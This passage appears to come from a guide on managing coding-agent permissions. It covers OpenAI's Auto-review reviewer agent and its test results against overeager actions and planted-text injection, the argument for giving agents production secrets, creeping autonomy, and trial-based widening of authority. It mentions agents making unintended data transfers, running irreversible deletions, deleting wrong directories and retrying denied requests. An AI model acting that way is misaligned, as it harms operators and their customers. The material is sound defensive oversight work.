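In its default mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox and asks a person before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways OpenAI's own staff responded to frequent prompts. Some users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. Others write rules that are far too broad, and a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Others approve commands without understanding them. Any of these responses can leave an agent with almost no limits, even when the team's written policy is strict.

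Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a separate agent instead of a person. That agent reads the conversation and the exact request, considers what the user wanted and what damage the action could do, then approves or denies the request. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant"; the sandbox stays the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

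| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests from real internal work | Approved 99.1% |
| Invented cases of an overeager agent | Denied 90.3% |
| Invented attacks through planted text, aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Denied 99.3% |
| The same kind of attack, with deletion and tampering included | Denied 90.2% |

The first row shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users had approved. This is weak evidence of safety, because users sometimes approve things they don't understand. The overeager cases, which cover unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, are closest to the accidents at PocketOS and in the shadow database incident. Auto-review would have allowed about one in ten of them. For the last row, OpenAI says that most of the attacks Auto-review missed were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

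A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs was less favourable. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to manipulate GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, through planted text. In Full Access, 19.03% succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, but the comparison still suggests that the reviewer greatly reduces successful manipulation and that a significant risk remains.

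OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead it, and it doesn't check actions that the sandbox already permits. The theatre could use it for the builder, because the builder has no production credentials and a wrong approval could damage only what the builder can reach. It would be a poor substitute for the person who approves a production release. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, even when its own automated check is on.

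Some of Auto-review's rules would suit any pipeline. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, so that it can't keep asking until something gets through. A user who overrides a denial authorises one retry of that exact action. If harmless requests keep arriving, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox with a narrow rule, such as one that allows `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests.

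### The case for giving agents production secrets

Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer, accepts much more risk. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) explains that his agents can use his server keys and email password and work directly on production machines. During an outage, an agent can read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, Gold has to do those steps himself, which he says is significantly slower.

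He compares this with hiring. A new teammate might install malware or fall for a phishing email, but he still gives them the access they need. He also thinks the newest models are much harder to trick with planted instructions than older ones, provided they work on a codebase he trusts. In his view, least privilege would be ideal, but today's controls are too coarse to apply it without constantly getting in the way. He argues that assuming agents will always need tight limits is partly a bet against the models improving further.

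Gold keeps the secrets in a vault. A command retrieves a secret by name when it runs, so the value normally stays out of the agent's conversation. This makes it less likely that a password ends up in a transcript or a log, where someone could find it and use it months later. It doesn't limit what the agent does with the password in the meantime, and Gold's agents can read the values directly if they need to. He is frank about this. An agent with full control of a production server can delete everything on it without ever seeing the key that let it in. He accepts that a proxy between the agent and the server helps, because it can restrict access, make it easier to revoke and keep a record, but an agent that still has full control can still destroy production. (Gold works for Clor, which makes the vault.)

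Gold's argument about planted text is stronger than his argument about mistakes. Better resistance to manipulation would not have saved PocketOS, because nobody had tricked the agent. Gold runs agents in containers partly because they still delete the wrong directory, but a container does not protect production when the agent is connected to it.

Gold does gain speed in an outage, but a team can get much of it while giving the agent less authority. The theatre could let an agent read the production logs and use a tool that returns the site to the last approved release, so that only a new fix would wait for a person. If the theatre bets on better models and removes a limit six months too early, it may lose bookings that it can't recover, which is much worse than the time it would lose by keeping the limit six months too long. Gold is also taking the risk with systems he runs himself, whereas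 the theatre would be risking its customers' bookings.

### When fewer roles are enough

A team can decide how much structure it needs by asking what it would lose if an agent destroyed everything it could reach. For a weekend prototype with invented data, the loss may be an afternoon's work. One agent in a container is then enough, without a reviewer or test controller, as long as the container holds no credentials for anything else. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

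A small team with a live product can still drop some roles. The theatre could let the builder draft the plan, since the manager approves it anyway, and replace the record-keeper with an ordinary program that compares approvals with releases. That would leave three agents and 30 cells to test instead of 50. A developer working alone might keep only a builder and a reviewer that starts in a fresh session.

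The separation from production should be the last limit to be removed. Once set up, a separate hosting account, backups that no agent can reach and a rule that a person makes each release take little work to maintain, and they protect the live data no matter how many agents there are.

Prototypes also tend to gain users gradually, so the team may not notice when a project stops being disposable. The team can decide beforehand which event will trigger the full limits, such as the first real customer, the first payment or the first password shared with another system.

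### How authority grows by small steps

Authority in an established pipeline can grow just as quietly. Barnes and colleagues call this autonomy escalation and leave open how to prevent it without giving up useful automation. Suppose the theatre's test controller receives these grants over five months, each to solve a real problem:

| Date | New authority | Reason | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Restart a stuck test deployment | Tests stalled overnight | 2 June |
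| 20 April | Read production logs | Compare errors with those in test | 20 July |
| 11 May | Edit deployment timeouts | Slow builds kept failing | 11 August |
| 6 July | Deploy help pages to production | Spelling fixes waited for days | 6 October |

Each of these requests is reasonable on its own, but together they let an agent that began with no access to production release there and edit the settings that govern releases. If the timeout is in the same file as the approval rules, the grant of 11 May may have let the agent edit those rules from the start.

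Barnes and colleagues warn of this but don't measure how often it happens. Anthropic's figures suggest it is common among individual users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of those rules would allow almost any program to run. Clicking "always allow" has a similar effect, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the system trusts. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

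A dated list of all the permissions granted to a role lets a person see how they have grown. The team should own this list, because without a shared one, what an agent may do could depend mostly on who started it. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy agents had, while the type of work explained 2.1%.

The expiry dates put fail-safe defaults into practice, because a grant ends if nobody renews it. The credential itself must expire on that date, or the list will record a limit that is not enforced. Whoever renews a grant reads the role's whole list and checks the log to see whether the agent used the permission. In the example, the grant of 2 March comes up for renewal on 2 June, and the person renewing it would also see that the controller can now edit deployment settings.

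### Widening one action at a time

Sometimes the team should widen a limit on purpose. Pang and colleagues write that authority can expand only with stronger means of verification and enough evidence for the additional risk.

The theatre starts with one narrow action, releasing text changes to its help pages. Mistakes there are easy to see and take minutes to reverse. It moves the help pages to their own hosting account and creates a publisher agent with a credential for that account only, so the test controller still has no access to production. One drawback is that the new agent and action increase the authority table from 50 cells to 66.

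Next, the team writes down what counts as a violation. It is a violation if the publisher tries to release a revision that nobody approved, include a file outside the help pages, release without a required check, or release the same change twice. The team has to settle this before the trial because it is tempting to excuse borderline cases afterwards.

The publisher then works under supervision, preparing and requesting each release while a person still carries it out. An attempt that the pipeline refuses counts as a violation, since it shows what the agent would have done without the gate.

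Pang and colleagues propose measures for evaluating pipelines like this, though they have not yet used them in a controlled test. The theatre adapts them as follows:

| Measure | What the theatre counts |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised transitions | Attempts outside the publisher's grant, with refused and completed attempts listed separately |
| Rejection of stale evidence | How often the pipeline refuses a release when a developer deliberately changes the text after approval |
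| Completeness of evidence | Releases that have a result for every required check |
| Recovery | Deliberately interrupted releases that still end in the correct state |
| Duplicate effects | Releases or notifications that happen twice |
| Load on people | The number of approvals and how long each one waits |
| Time to a verified outcome | Hours from the request until someone or something confirms that the new text is live |
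| Reconstruction | Releases that a person outside the project can explain from the records alone |

Barnes and colleagues would also count how often people override the agent and how often its changes break something that used to work. The load on people matters because the trial is meant to reduce it. If the approvals take only ten minutes a month, the theatre can keep them and leave the agent's permissions as they are.

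The team uses a threshold it set at the start to decide whether the publisher passes. If it does, the team gives it a grant with an expiry date, and a person continues to check a random sample of its releases. Before the grant begins, a developer tests that they can revoke the publisher's credential and restore the previous version of the pages. Once the grant begins, any completed violation suspends it until the team has found the cause.

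### How much a clean record proves

The threshold depends on how many trials the theatre can run. Suppose that each release has the same probability *p* of a violation and that the releases are independent. The chance of *n* clean releases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
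|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 30 or more trials and no violations, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. This is the highest violation rate still consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. MewDesign's audit had three test releases, and an agent that broke the rules half the time would still complete three in a row without a violation one time in eight. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

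The formula overstates the agent's reliability if the trials are too alike. Three hundred spelling corrections are little evidence of how the publisher would handle a page that someone had moved or renamed. The count also has to restart when the model or its instructions change, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. If the theatre changes its help pages eight times a week, 300 trials will take about nine months, and the theatre may well have changed the model by then.

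The upper bound also depends on who checks for violations. If the theatre relied on a person who caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, 300 trials with no reported violations would support an upper bound of 7.3% (1.0% divided by the catch rate) instead of 1.0%. A program should therefore compare each request with the approval and the list of permitted files. The team can plant a few violations to find out how many the program catches.

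### Actions that may never qualify

Counting violations works for help pages because they change often and mistakes do little harm. Changes to the structure of the live bookings database are rare, and a bad one may permanently destroy records. If the theatre makes six such changes in a year without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still 39%.

The theatre also needs a much lower violation rate here. If letting an agent work alone saves £50 each time and a violation costs £50,000, the theatre breaks even at a rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is no higher would take about 3,000 trials without a violation, or 500 years at six trials a year. Each trial on the live database also risks a real violation. Rehearsals on a copy are safer and can be much more frequent, but they can't show that the agent will pick the right database in a live run.

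A team can sometimes replace the action with one that it can undo. Instead of deleting old bookings, the theatre's agent might mark them as deleted, and a person would remove them permanently after 30 days. Marking a booking has its own row in the table, and the agent can earn autonomy for it through separate trials. The team could also give the agent a tool that can add a column to the database but can't remove or overwrite anything, so that the protection no longer depends on the agent's track record. At ten minutes each, six remaining changes a year would take a developer one hour.
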